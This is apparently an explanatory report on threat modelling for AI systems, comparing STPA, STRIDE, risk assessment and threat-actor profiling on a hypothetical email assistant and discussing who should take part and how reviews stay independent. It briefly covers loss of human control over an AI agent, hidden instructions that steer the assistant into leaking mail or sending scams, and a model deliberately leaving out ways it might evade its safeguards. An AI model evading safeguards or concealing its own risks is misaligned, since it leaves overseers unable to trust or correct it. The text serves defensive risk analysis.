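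Touzet and colleagues describe a bow-tie diagram, which joins a fault tree to an event tree around one critical event. In their example, the critical event is a human losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. The barriers on the left, such as limits on computing resources, are meant to prevent that event, and those on the right, such as an internationally coordinated shutdown, are meant to contain it.

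Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), developed at MIT, treats safety as a control problem. Analysts first name the losses they want to avoid and the hazardous conditions that could lead to them. They then diagram the controllers, the actions each can take and the feedback each receives. They look for four types of unsafe control action: a controller fails to act, acts when it should not, acts at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops too soon or carries on too long. Finally, they write scenarios that explain how each unsafe action could come about.

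The action "send" can go wrong even when no part of the system is broken. The assistant might never send an urgent reply, send a contract to the wrong person, send a draft before the user has finished it, or keep sending reminders to a customer after the user has settled the matter.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapted STPA to a calendar agent that can list events, change them and send email. In their example, a user books an appointment for treatment of a sexually transmitted disease that clashes with a work meeting. The agent offers to move the meeting, the user agrees, and the agent's email to colleagues reveals the reason, all without an attacker. The researchers listed the people involved, including the other attendees, and what each one values, then defined losses from those values. For example, they listed a leak of private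 information as a loss because people value privacy, and late notice because they value timely communication.

They used the losses to derive rules that a separate program could enforce, such as blocking private event details from outgoing email. They tested the rules on a formal model of the agent, using software that checks every sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules, but none once they were added. This is strong evidence about the simplified model, but a real agent would also need correct labels on its data, because the rules would not protect a medical appointment that someone had labelled public.

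Analysts can apply STPA to much larger dangers. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) includes a safety constraint that safeguards must always match the actual capabilities and autonomy of the deployed model. If the model outgrows them, the system must detect the mismatch and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the model. A search for faulty components could miss this hazard, because every safeguard might still work as designed.

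Systems-theoretic analysis takes a lot of labour, and according to *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), cost limits its use more than any lack of value does. The paper presents an AI-assisted tool for the work, then applies one such method, STPA, to the tool itself. One hazard it identified was a safety report being emailed with unresolved errors.

### Methods for frontier AI

The nuclear power and aerospace industries have long used probabilistic risk assessment, which combines techniques such as fault and event trees with estimates of likelihood and severity. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains why the method does not transfer directly to AI. Engineers cannot divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates, as they can with the generators, lines and breakers of a power grid. An AI system may also fail in ways its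 designers never considered.

Their adaptation starts from four aspects of an AI system: its capabilities, its knowledge of particular fields, its affordances (the access and surroundings that let it act) and the areas of life it could affect. A taxonomy under these headings narrows in stages to individual hazards. The hazards listed at the lowest level are only examples, and assessors have to add those that apply to their own system.

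Assessors then use three kinds of analysis. In bottleneck analysis, they raise one aspect to its highest plausible level while keeping the others fixed. If the email assistant became far more persuasive, fraud would stand out as a risk. If it gained access to the user's bank account, misreading an invoice could lead it to make a mistaken payment. In competence-incompetence analysis, assessors separate harm that the AI causes by doing something well, such as writing convincing scam letters, from harm that it causes by doing something badly, such as judging what is confidential. In the third kind, they look for aspects that make each other worse. For example, an error-prone assistant can clear a backlog so quickly that it makes fifty mistakes before anyone notices the first.

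Assessors trace pathways forwards from the AI system and backwards from the harm, recording their uncertainty at each step. They then place likelihood and severity in broad bands. The method deliberately favours breadth over depth. Wisakanto and colleagues would rather have "a mediocre answer to the right question" than an excellent answer to the wrong one. This preference is sensible when a team is still looking for threats, but less helpful when the team has to choose between two safeguards for the same threat, because that choice may depend on details of a single pathway.

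Threat-actor profiling begins with the person who might misuse the AI. Zhang proposes six attributes: technical skill with AI, prior knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, equipment and facilities, money, and time. Each has four or five tiers, which for money range from under $1,000 to over $10 million.

One of Zhang's examples is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone with little money but has several months and access to a university laboratory. This person already knows the biology, so testing whether the AI can answer biology questions would reveal little. Zhang recommends testing whether the AI helps trained biologists with planning. For a small criminal group that lacks knowledge of its targets, Zhang recommends testing whether the AI speeds up research on those targets.

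The profiles are aimed especially at developers of open-weight models, who have to anticipate attackers before a release they can't reverse. But a profile's precision depends on the person who fills it in. Zhang places the graduate researcher in the second tier for technical skill, which is for people who run their own AI models, yet describes the researcher as having little experience beyond consumer chat interfaces. A tester who followed the tier would give participants more technical help than one who followed the description.

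Company policies are often vaguer still. Zhang examined the published frameworks of twelve developers as of April 2026. Magic specified an attacker with three months, $1 million of computing and the ability of a talented computer science undergraduate. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" without defining them, and Cohere, Naver and Nvidia described no attackers for weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Details about the attacker affect which tests are adequate. A one-afternoon test of the email assistant may be enough for an impatient fraudster, but it would reveal little about one willing to write to a victim for weeks.

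### Starting from a capability or an outcome

The Frontier Model Forum advises analysts to work both forwards from capabilities and backwards from catastrophes. Frontier developers still differ over which should lead.

Ziosi and colleagues find that many company frameworks concentrate on capabilities and on tendencies such as undermining safeguards, and address access and deployment less systematically. Developers can observe a new capability, and it may point to a harm that nobody had listed. But a capability such as fluent writing has thousands of possible uses, nearly all harmless, so the team needs another way to decide which to investigate.

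Meta starts by naming catastrophic outcomes. It then uses threat modelling to develop scenarios that could produce each outcome, and identifies the key capabilities that would enable each scenario. Its thresholds depend on whether a model would substantially contribute to a scenario. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework (Version 1.1)* already had this structure, and the second version, which the company announced in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), keeps it.

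Starting from outcomes gives every test a stated purpose, but an outcome missing from the list gets no scenarios or tests. Meta tries to compensate by holding workshops to look for new outcomes and by running threat modelling exercises when a model has new capabilities. So even a company that starts from outcomes relies on changes in capabilities to judge when its list is out of date.

### Three methods applied to the email assistant

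Suppose three teams examine the same assistant. The first uses STRIDE and gets the results in the earlier table. The second uses STPA and lists the user and the user's regular correspondents as the people who could suffer a loss. The third starts from a feared outcome, a stranger losing savings to email fraud, and works backwards to build a tree of its possible causes.

For that outcome, the victim must send money AND the fraudster must be able to collect it. The victim might send money after exchanging friendly messages with someone new for weeks, OR because a message seems to come from someone the victim knows. The first branch leads to a criminal who uses the assistant to run many conversations at once. The second leads to anyone who can send mail from a real user's account, either with a stolen key or through hidden instructions.

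| Threat | Found with STRIDE? | Found with STPA? | Found by working back from fraud? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instructions make the assistant leak mail | Yes, as tampering and disclosure | Yes, as a cause of an unsafe "send" | No; the tree includes hidden instructions only as a way to send scams |
| A thief uses a stolen key to read mail | Yes, as spoofing | Probably not, because the thief bypasses the assistant | No; the tree includes the key only as a way to impersonate the user |
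| Nobody can prove who wrote a message | Yes, as repudiation | Only if the team lists disputes as a loss | No |
| A paying user runs a fraud | No; the user has permission for every action | Only if the team adds strangers to its list and treats the user as a possible criminal | Yes |
| A confidential contract goes to the wrong person | Possibly, as disclosure, though the team is looking for attackers | Yes, as an unsafe "send" | No |
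| The user gradually stops reading drafts | No | Yes, as feedback that no longer works | No |

The teams would also recommend different safeguards. The STRIDE team would ask for better key storage and reliable logs. The STPA team would want a check on recipients and an approval screen that people actually read. The third team would want limits on simultaneous conversations with strangers, which neither of the others had a reason to suggest. If the developer had hired only one team, that team's method would have determined which of these safeguards the developer considered.

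These verdicts are judgements, and an experienced analyst could stretch any of the methods to cover more. A STRIDE specialist who has seen a fraud case may well add fraud to the list. But that addition comes from the specialist's experience, and another team could follow STRIDE correctly and miss fraud.

A developer could reasonably use more than one method. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were moving towards agreement that the field will need several risk models, partly because different decisions call for different structures. There is no consensus on which structure suits which risk. The table supports choosing methods with different starting points. An attack tree for the user's mailbox would add detail to the STRIDE analysis but mostly cover the same ground, whereas the tree that starts from a stranger's savings includes people the other two teams left out.

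### Where methods for bounded systems strain

HAZOP works best when engineers can say what a system is meant to do. A pump should move a certain amount of liquid, so "more" and "less" have clear meanings. The email assistant should help with email, which could include negotiating a lease, consoling a friend or drafting a resignation. A team could not list all the ways it might depart from that purpose. Doshi and colleagues chose a narrow calendar agent because they consider it difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one. Narrowing the product is a solution where customers will accept it, but not for a developer whose selling point is generality.

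Microsoft points out that behaviour which occurs once in a million interactions may occur thousands of times a day in a global product. A team therefore cannot safely ignore an odd use of the assistant just because hardly anyone would try it.

Interacting systems can cause problems that a separate analysis of each system could miss. For example, two people's assistants might be arranging a meeting by email, each following a rule to answer promptly and propose an alternative. By morning, they could have exchanged four hundred messages and cancelled half a week of appointments. STPA can represent this loop if the team includes both assistants in its diagram, but the developer of one may know nothing about the other.

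Attackers and defenders also respond to each other. A fraudster who meets a limit on bulk sending, for example, may open more accounts. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models show a single likely attack against a fixed defence. Analysts can include these responses in a model, but each one adds assumptions to justify. They can instead keep the model simple and revise it often, or simulate many interacting attackers and defenders. Workshop participants doubted that the field had the resources to keep up.

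Harms that build up slowly are hard to represent in trees, which need a definite event at the top or the start. Users may gradually stop reading drafts, for example, and people may gradually stop trusting email because so much of it is fraudulent. Wisakanto and colleagues include ways to describe how small effects accumulate and spread through society, but assessors still have to judge when the total becomes serious. For the email assistant, a team could set a threshold, such as users approving half of all drafts within two seconds, and treat crossing it as the event. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, but the developer could measure approval times from the first day of use.

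## Deciding who takes part

Whichever method a developer chooses, it has to decide who joins the threat modelling team, whom the team consults and who has the final say. Dividing the work into separate jobs first helps, because few people are suited to all of them. A biologist may be able to estimate how hard it is to grow a virus, but has no special right to decide how many deaths are acceptable. A fraud victim may know how a scammer won their trust, but probably can't estimate how many scams a new AI model will make possible.

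The table divides threat modelling into five jobs. Threat modelling here includes the estimates that turn a threat model into a risk model. All five jobs require knowledge, and some also require standing, which here means a right to take part because you would bear the harm or have to answer for the decision. Deployers are companies that build someone else's AI model into a product or service.

| Job | Knowledge needed | Standing needed | Who claims a part |
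|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | What the product does, how people use it and whom it could reach | A good deal, because the scope determines whose harm counts | Developers' staff, deployers, regulators, affected people |
| Listing pathways | How criminals, accidents and AI systems cause harm | Little, because anyone can suggest a pathway | Security and biology experts, developers' staff, deployers, governments with secret intelligence, affected people, AI systems used as analysts |
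| Estimating pathways | Past events, test results and practice in forecasting | Little | Developers' testers, outside specialists, governments, AI systems |
| Judging what risk is acceptable | The estimates, the benefits of the product and the cost of safeguards | A great deal | Company leaders, regulators, the public |
| Reviewing the result | Enough to find mistakes in the other four jobs | Independence from the developer | Outside reviewers, government institutes, researchers |

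Ziosi and colleagues suggest who is best placed to work on each open problem in frontier AI risk management. They suggest that affected people help set criteria for acceptable risk and anticipate consequences, but for making risk models comprehensive they name only developers, researchers and specialists in fields such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. That list makes sense for modelling a pathway to a biological weapon, but for the email assistant it would leave out office workers and fraud victims.

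Touzet and colleagues describe one way to divide the work, in which developers build the risk models, independent experts audit them, and regulators compare the results with a limit the regulators set in advance. They offer this only as an option, because nobody has settled who should do the modelling, who should audit it or whether the results should be public.

### How professional teams share the work

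The most detailed account of who does what comes from ordinary software security. *Threat modeling* (Yskout, Heyman and colleagues, 2020) draws on 20 projects that the security company Toreon carried out for nine customers between 2014 and 2019. The researchers came from the Belgian university KU Leuven and from Toreon itself. A project typically involved about ten people, such as business owners, software architects, developers, infrastructure specialists and security experts, though not all took part in every phase.

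The table shows how Toreon's threat modelling experts spent their 45 hours on one project, where everyone already knew the process.

| Phase | Who took part | Experts' hours |
|---|---|---|
| Kick-off meeting to agree on scope and goals | Experts and the customer's staff | 3 |
| Session to draw a model of the system | Experts and the customer's staff | 7 |
| Correcting and completing the drawing | One expert | 8 |
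| Session to find threats | Experts and the customer's staff | 8 |
| Analysing and ranking the threats | One expert | 8 |
| Preparing the review | One expert | 4 |
| Internal quality check | One expert, a colleague of the first | 4 |
| Review meeting | Experts and the customer's staff | 3 |

Across the 20 projects, the experts spent an average of about 69 hours per project, with a standard deviation of 32, so projects of 40 and 100 hours were both ordinary. These figures exclude the other participants' time.

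Experts spent more than half of the 45 hours working alone. Yskout and colleagues explain that the group sessions are lively and sometimes chaotic. They build a shared understanding, but people overlook parts of the system, and notes don't always capture what someone meant. An expert therefore goes through everything again afterwards and catches some of the group's errors. The expert can also make mistakes when checking a long list by hand, or may not know a particular technology, and the group catches some of these errors.

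The study describes one company's habits and does not measure whether the teams found the right threats. It also concerns threats to a customer's system, and everyone it lists helps to run or build that system. A team that copied the list for the email assistant would therefore have nobody to represent the strangers a fraudster might cheat.

### Small expert groups and broad participation

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, written by fifteen security and privacy practitioners, makes the best-known case for broad participation. Its answer to who should do threat modelling is "You. Everyone." It recommends diverse teams that include subject experts and warns against relying on a "Hero Threat Modeler", someone with a supposedly innate talent for the work. The reasoning is that people in different jobs see different parts of a system. The Manifesto is based on its writers'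 experience and offers no experiments in support.

There is also a good case for small groups of specialists. They can work quickly and keep secrets, and only a few people in the world understand some pathways well. A large group may produce a long list of threats that nobody has time to rank. Specialists may also spread their attention more evenly across types of threat. Tuma and Mbaka (2022), in *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis*, cite earlier studies in which experts covered the range of STRIDE categories, while non-experts reported mostly tampering, denial of service and information disclosure. They also set out a plan for experiments on how students' gender, background and nationality affect the threats the students find, because past research had largely ignored such factors.

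The largest comparison of mixed and specialist teams found no clear difference. *The best laid plans or lack thereof* (Shreeve, Hallett and colleagues, 2021) analysed 208 sessions of a tabletop game with 948 players, including security specialists, police officers, board members, lawyers and students. Each team had to protect a small hydroelectric company. In each of four rounds, the team received $100,000 of game money to spend on defences such as firewalls, staff training or a threat assessment, then learned which attacks had succeeded.

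About half the teams were mixed. Of these, 32% suffered a loss that put the company out of business, compared with 28% of teams whose members shared a background, a difference that chance could explain. Among the surviving teams, more diverse ones lost slightly less money, but the correlation was only 0.11 and not statistically significant. Security specialists did no better than anyone else. The researchers also studied transcripts from eight teams of security specialists, only one of which had used any systematic threat modelling. Others bought familiar products because "you have to have a Firewall", and ignored threat information that the game had given them.

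These results suggest that neither diversity nor expertise guarantees good decisions. They are weaker evidence about who should list pathways, because the players chose from a fixed menu of defences against attacks that the designers had already written. A mixed team's main advantage ought to be in thinking of attacks that haven't been listed. Real teams are also hard to compare fairly. *Finding Security Threats That Matter* (2019), an industrial case study, cautions that its teams' results may have depended on their members' background knowledge and how well they worked together.

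Other evidence comes from comparing the risks that different groups describe. *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) lists 2,863 distinct risks found in about 460,000 model cards, the short documents in which developers describe their AI models on the website Hugging Face. It compares these with researchers' lists of risks and with 869 incidents, mostly from news reports. Developers wrote mainly about technical problems such as bias and unsafe output, and researchers about broader effects on society. Both groups paid little attention to fraud and manipulation, which were common among the incidents.

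This is direct evidence that a team of developers and academics could miss the fraud pathway in the email assistant's threat model. But the developers may not have thought hard about the question. Of the 64,116 cards with a risk section, 96% had one that exactly duplicated another card's, and most of the sections gave no real information. The developers were also a much wider group than the staff of frontier companies.

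Users notice harms that experts group together or leave out. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) analyses social media posts about AI and finds four kinds of privacy harm where a leading expert taxonomy has one category. It also finds people grieving because a company shut down their AI companion, a harm with no direct equivalent in any expert taxonomy the researchers reviewed. But users rarely wrote about harms to society as a whole, which are hard to trace to a particular product.

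Users also tend to miss failures whose causes they can't see. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) presented 960 Americans with scenarios based on real incidents. Participants widely recognised failures visible in an AI system's output, such as invented facts, but were often unaware of failures that began with a developer's choices about data or release.

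How wide a range of people to include therefore depends on the pathway. For fraud, messages sent to the wrong recipients and drafts nobody read, a developer should ask victims, office workers and bank staff, who have seen these things happen. For a biological weapon, a wider group would add little to the list of laboratory steps and would make the details harder to protect. The smaller group should still include people from more than one discipline, since a biologist and a police investigator will probably disagree about where a plot is most likely to fail.

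Broad expert panels can also have gaps. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) collected judgements from 272 experts. Of the 211 whose region it lists, 79% came from North America or Europe and two from Africa. Nine experts worked for frontier AI companies. Such a panel may know little about how scams work in places where people keep their savings on their phones, or about capabilities that companies haven't yet released.

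It is also unclear how to choose people who know a harm from experience. *Provocation on Expertise in Social Impact Evaluations of Generative AI (and Beyond)* (2024) distinguishes these "experiential experts" from experts in a field, and leaves open how many of each are enough, who decides and how to resolve their disagreements. Disagreements are manageable when the team is listing pathways, because it can write down both views, but they are harder to handle when the team has to settle on a scope or a single decision.

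### Whether experts can settle facts and the public acceptable risk

A common proposal is that experts should estimate the risks and the public, usually through its government, should decide how much risk to accept. Nuclear safety in the United Kingdom shows why this division is appealing. According to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), the UK considers a risk of death to a member of the public "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Engineers can estimate where a power station falls on this scale, but they can't determine by measurement where the limits should be.

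The people harmed by AI also differ from those who profit from it. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) finds that most publicly reported incidents harmed people who were not using the AI system. In the incidents *AI Harmonics* (2025) studied, users and vulnerable groups suffered the most harms, while investors suffered almost none. Press reports are an imperfect sample, but a company that sets its own risk limit is deciding how much risk other people should bear. Ziosi and colleagues point out that the American aviation regulator, rather than the manufacturers, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

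The proposal works well once everyone agrees on what to measure, but it has problems at the earlier stage of setting the scope. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, for instance, excludes most email fraud before any expert makes an estimate. Experts can't determine through research whether fraud against pensioners is too minor to include. If the public joins only at the end, it can accept or reject the listed risks but may never learn which ones the developer left out.

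The choice of units is also partly a value judgement. Suppose one kind of fraud takes $10,000 from each of 100 wealthy people, and another takes $500 from each of 1,000 pensioners. Two teams could agree on these facts and still rank the frauds differently, without either making an error. A team that counts money would rate the first as twice as bad, because it takes $1 million rather than $500,000, while a team that counts victims would rate the second as ten times as bad.

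A similar choice arises when the evidence is poor. Touzet and colleagues describe two traditions in safety engineering. In deterministic analysis, engineers assume bad conditions and check whether the system would still be safe, while in probabilistic analysis they aim for the most realistic estimate. For a fraud pathway, a pessimistic team might assume that spam filters will fail, and a realistic one might use their average performance. Choosing between these approaches involves deciding whether it would be worse to pay for an unnecessary safeguard or to leave people unprotected. Experts often make this choice without telling anyone.

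The public also needs facts. People can't sensibly judge whether the email assistant's risks are acceptable if they don't know that it can send messages without approval. Li and colleagues' findings suggest that many people would need an explanation of how design choices cause harm before they could compare safeguards.

A better division of roles would involve affected people twice: on the scope and its exclusions, before experts list any pathways, and on acceptable risk, after experts have made their estimates. The experts would say where they had been deliberately pessimistic and how the ranking would change if they used another unit. This would take longer, and a company could reasonably object that it can't hold a consultation for every update. The company could instead consult on a scope that covers several versions, and consult again when a new version can do something materially different.

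There is little evidence on how well public participation in these decisions works. *Envisioning Stakeholder-Action Pairs to Mitigate Negative Impacts of AI* (2025) presents a method for asking lay people what should be done about AI's effects and by whom, and for turning their answers into short fact sheets for policymakers. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) drew on a roundtable and an online workshop with people from universities, industry, civil society and government. Both exercises inform decisions that someone else will make. Ziosi and colleagues report that methods for systematically involving affected people remain limited or underused, despite evidence that involving them leads to fairer definitions of a problem.

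Companies have done little to fill the gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one developer 0% for consulting the public or regulators about acceptable risk, because the researchers found no evidence that it had asked either.

The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024) could serve as an example of how to set a scope. Thirty countries, the European Union and the United Nations nominated an advisory panel, which commented on the report's scope at the start and later on the full draft. The independent experts who wrote the report kept full discretion over its content. A developer could similarly ask an outside panel to comment on the scope of its threat model, and publish its replies to the comments. The developer's panel would also need members of the public, because governments nominated mainly scientists and officials to the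 report's panel.

### Secrecy and open scrutiny

Some threat models contain information hazards, which are true facts that could help someone cause harm if they spread. For example, a detailed pathway to a biological weapon shows which steps stop most people. Developers can use that information to decide where to put safeguards, but attackers can also use it to work out which steps to get help with. Nobody can recall a published document, so one careless disclosure could matter for decades. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) notes that detailed documentation of how safeguards work could also help people get around them.

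Governments have another reason for secrecy. An intelligence agency may know that a particular group is trying to acquire a pathogen, but revealing this could expose an informant. The Forum acknowledges that developers may lack the data or expertise to test a model in classified areas and suggests that outside assessors may be particularly helpful there. An official might tell a developer that a pathway deserves more attention without explaining why. The developer would have to take the advice on trust, and so would any reviewer without security clearance.

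Open scrutiny lets more people spot a missing pathway or a bad assumption. Outsiders also can't tell whether a secret analysis exists at all. Publishing some detail can be useful even for the most dangerous subjects, as with xAI's list of steps towards a weapon.

A company that is required to publish everything may write down less, though, particularly about weaknesses it hasn't fixed. In comments to CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, the working group behind the Threat Modeling Manifesto warned that a call for transparency must not deter organisations from doing threat modelling at all.

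A developer can publish some parts of a threat model and restrict access to others. Criminals already know how email fraud works, so the developer of the email assistant could publish nearly everything except unfixed security flaws and the settings of its fraud monitor. A frontier developer could publish the scope, the exclusions, the kinds of attacker and harm, and the names of its reviewers, but show the individual steps of a weapons pathway only to people with clearance.

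Somebody still has to decide which details are too dangerous to publish. A developer that decides alone could hide an embarrassing weakness by calling it an information hazard. It would be safer for reviewers to see the full document and state publicly whether they agree with what the developer withheld. This would give outsiders some assurance without revealing the dangerous details to attackers.

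### The developer's knowledge and its conflict of interest

Developers' staff know things before a model's release that nobody else can easily learn, such as what it can do, which tools it will have and which safeguards failed in early tests. They can also change the product on the day they discover a problem. The Frontier Model Forum argues on these grounds that outside assessments can complement a developer's internal work but not replace it.

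The developer also has a financial interest in finding few serious threats. A serious threat can delay a product or require an expensive safeguard, and a competitor may release first. This can bias even honest people. Those who have spent a year building a fraud monitor will tend to believe that it works, and a manager facing a deadline may find an optimistic estimate more convincing than a pessimistic one.

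The conflict does more damage in some tasks than in others. When a team lists pathways, an employee who plays down fraud does little harm as long as a fraud investigator can add it. Setting too narrow a scope does more harm because it excludes pathways before the investigator can suggest them. A biased estimate can also decide the outcome on its own if it puts the risk just below a limit. Developers should therefore take a leading part in listing pathways but have less control over the scope, the final estimates and the judgement of acceptable risk.

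Other industries separate these roles inside an organisation as well as outside it. Touzet and colleagues describe SUBSAFE, the US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight, which separates design, control of materials, and construction and testing so that each can provide an independent check. In an AI company, the people who estimate a risk could similarly report to a different executive from those who want to release the product. This would help with everyday pressure, but both groups would still work for a company that profits from the release.

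Deployers can supply some of the information developers lack. A company that builds the email assistant into its customer service system sees how staff use it, and a bank sees where the money goes after a fraud. But deployers have commercial interests too and may not want to tell a supplier about their own failures. Developers can ask for this information in their contracts, and a regulator could collect it from several companies and share the patterns without naming the companies.

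### AI systems as analysts

AI systems can already help with some of the jobs. Rao and colleagues list several tools for anticipating risks. Farsight shows AI product developers news about related incidents and helps them explore possible harms and who might suffer them. RiskRAG uses model cards and past incidents to suggest risks for a particular model. The researchers also used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to sort the risks in their own study into categories, and it agreed with human labels on 84% of a sample of 50.

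Current AI models are much more capable than earlier ones, and Yskout and colleagues found that people make mistakes at tasks like going through a long list without losing concentration. They recommend that automation make suggestions while an expert stays in control, because no tool contains all the relevant knowledge.

An AI system has no standing to decide whose harm counts or how much risk is acceptable. It may also be unreliable at analysing its own conduct. If a team asks a model to list the ways it might evade its safeguards, the model may miss the same possibilities it would miss in testing, or it may leave some out deliberately. It would be better to use a model from another company, along with people who make their own list before reading either model's. If every developer relied on the same AI tool, all their threat models could omit the same pathway. Staff can also create an information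 hazard by pasting a weapons pathway into a service that another company runs.

### What makes a reviewer independent

An external reviewer may not be independent of the developer. Ziosi and colleagues cite research on early AI audits which found that many external audits were hybrids of internal and external review. The developer chose and paid the auditor, decided what the auditor would examine and could sometimes veto the publication of bad results. Each of these powers can weaken a review.

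A developer that selects its reviewer can choose one known to be lenient. If the developer also pays, the reviewer has a reason to please it in the hope of more work. A developer that sets the scope could ask a reviewer of the email assistant to check the protection against hidden instructions and leave out fraud. If it controls publication, it could publish only favourable reviews. Ziosi and colleagues also report that these conditions can lead reviewers to favour quick numerical tests over slower studies of how people use a system.

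They list several possible remedies. A regulator could keep a list of approved auditors and rotate them between companies. Public money or a shared industry fund could pay the auditors. Reviewers could declare their conflicts of interest and have a legal right to publish critical findings. Researchers who test a model in good faith could be protected from lawsuits and from losing their accounts. The law would have to define good faith carefully, or an attacker could claim the same protection.

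The Frontier Model Forum has a narrower idea of independence, which stresses independent judgement and methods. It says internal assessors can do some open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that built the original tests. An internal assessor may well find technical errors that an outsider would miss, but is in a weak position to publish a report criticising their employer.

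The auditors promised under the White House Accord will be an early test of auditor independence. The six companies agreed to hire them, which suggests that the companies will also select and pay them. If so, their independence will depend heavily on whether they can extend the scope of an audit and publish what they find.

The Frontier Model Forum notes that few outside organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments of frontier models. Many of the people who know enough have worked for a developer or hope to. A strict independence rule that excluded everyone with past ties might leave only reviewers who can't follow the argument. A more practical rule would forbid current financial ties, assign at least two organisations to each important review and require reviewers to disclose past ties.

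### How much access a review needs

A reviewer of the threat model mainly needs documents, including the scope and its exclusions, the pathways the team considered and rejected, the assumptions, and the evidence behind each estimate. A reviewer who sees only the final list of pathways can check what it contains but can't tell why fraud, for example, is missing. For a confidential weapons pathway, the reviewer may have to read the documents on the developer's premises or in a government facility.

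Reviewers need more access to check claims about what the AI model can do. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a reviewer who wants to repeat a developer's test may need a nearly identical version of the model, the exact prompts and the scoring rules. To find out what an attacker could achieve after getting past the safeguards, the reviewer may need a version with fewer safeguards. Ziosi and colleagues report that tests which examine only a model's outputs miss some risks and are not enough for a rigorous safety assessment. Reviewers may also need to study the model's training data or internal workings.

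Developers worry that each extra kind of access creates another chance for someone to steal the model or leak its secrets. The Frontier Model Forum recommends giving assessors only the minimum information necessary. This is a sensible security principle, but it doesn't settle who decides what is necessary. If the developer decides, assessors may never learn about a document that would have changed their conclusion. Assessors could at least publish a list of what they asked for and did not receive.

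Reviewers also need confidentiality, because a developer that sees their private tests in advance could train its model to pass them. Ziosi and colleagues call the need to protect both sides "mutual privacy" and say that researchers have hardly explored it, although secure computing environments and encrypted tests may help.

The Frontier Model Forum finds reviews of test methods most valuable early, while the developer can still change the design, and the same applies to reviews of the threat model. A reviewer who points out a missing fraud pathway before testing starts can get a test added, but one who does so the week before release has to argue for a delay. Reviewers who see only documents can spot weak reasoning, such as treating a lack of evidence of harm as proof of safety, but they can't tell whether a safeguard works as described.

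### Two ways to allocate the jobs

The email assistant needs people with everyday knowledge, and most of its threat model can be public. The following allocation is one reasonable arrangement.

| Job | Who leads | Who else takes part | What is contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | The product team | A consumer group, deployers and people who often receive email from strangers | Whether losses to people who never use the assistant count, and whether the consumer group can insist on including them |
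| Listing pathways | A security engineer and a fraud investigator | Office workers, fraud victims, bank staff and an AI tool that searches past incidents | How many victims and users are enough |
| Estimating pathways | The developer's analysts | The fraud investigator, banks and an outside statistician | How much private data the developer and the banks should share |
| Judging acceptable risk | A consumer protection regulator sets a limit, and company leaders decide within it | The public, through a consultation | Whether a regulator should set such a limit for an ordinary product |
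| Reviewing the result | A security firm and a fraud specialist from a regulator's list | Anyone who reads the published version | Who pays, and whether a small developer can afford it |

The KU Leuven average of 69 hours is a rough guide to how much expert time it takes to model threats to the assistant. Covering fraud and accidents as well would take longer. A small company could save money by reusing a published threat model for a similar assistant and concentrating on the differences, though it would inherit any mistakes in that model.

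When a frontier model might help someone make a biological weapon, a smaller group should handle the details and a wider group should make the decisions.

| Job | Who leads | Who else takes part | What is contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the scope | The developer and a regulator | An outside panel that includes members of the public and publishes its comments | Whether the regulator can reject an exclusion |
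| Listing pathways | Biologists, security specialists and the developer's staff, all with clearance | Government officials with secret intelligence, and AI tools on secure computers | How much wider researchers should see, and whether to trust intelligence that nobody can check |
| Estimating pathways | Outside specialists, who record their estimates before they see the developer's | The developer's testers and government scientists | Whether numbers are meaningful for an event with few precedents |
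| Judging acceptable risk | Governments | The public, through elected representatives and consultation | Whether governments should take this decision away from companies, and which governments |
| Reviewing the result | At least two organisations with clearance, which a regulator selects and a shared fund pays | Government AI institutes, including foreign ones | Access to the model's internal workings, and the right to publish |

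A developer could carry out parts of both allocations now, without a new law. For example, it could invite a fraud investigator to a workshop or ask outside biologists to record their estimates separately. Only governments can set a binding limit on risk or give reviewers a legal right to publish.

The hardest disagreement is over which public should judge the risk from a frontier model. A pathogen would cross borders, so people in a country with no AI developers could die from a risk that another country's government had accepted. An international limit would give them a say, but it would take years to negotiate, and companies release new models every few months. Until one exists, a national regulator could at least require developers to count deaths abroad the same as deaths at home.

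## Checking whether a threat model is complete

After a team finishes a threat model, someone still has to judge whether anything important is missing. People use "complete" for four different claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | What would support it | What could still be missing |
|---|---|---|
| The team considered every item on a reference list | A written decision on each item | Anything the list's authors left out |
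| The team examined every part of the system | A diagram and notes on each part | Anything outside the diagram, or any kind of harm the team did not look for |
| The categories cover every possibility | A logical argument that nothing can fall outside them | The particular threats within each category |
| The harm left out is too small to affect the decision | Evidence about how much harm unlisted threats could do | Only threats that do not matter for this decision |

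A reviewer can easily check a claim that a threat model covers a reference list by looking for the team's decision on each item. But the result depends on which list the team used. For example, a team that considers all six STRIDE categories can still leave out fraud by a paying user.

Examining every part of a system has a similar weakness. *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions* (Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues) summarises the usual version of STRIDE, in which analysts consider two threat categories for each outside party, six for each process, and three for each data store or data flow. A small diagram of the email assistant might show two outside parties (the user and a correspondent), one process (the assistant), one data store (the mailbox) and four data flows, which makes 2 × 2 + 6 + 3 + 4 × 3 = 25 checks. For the correspondent, the team would consider only whether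 someone could impersonate that person and whether that person could deny having done something. The team could complete all 25 checks without considering whether the assistant might help someone cheat the correspondent.

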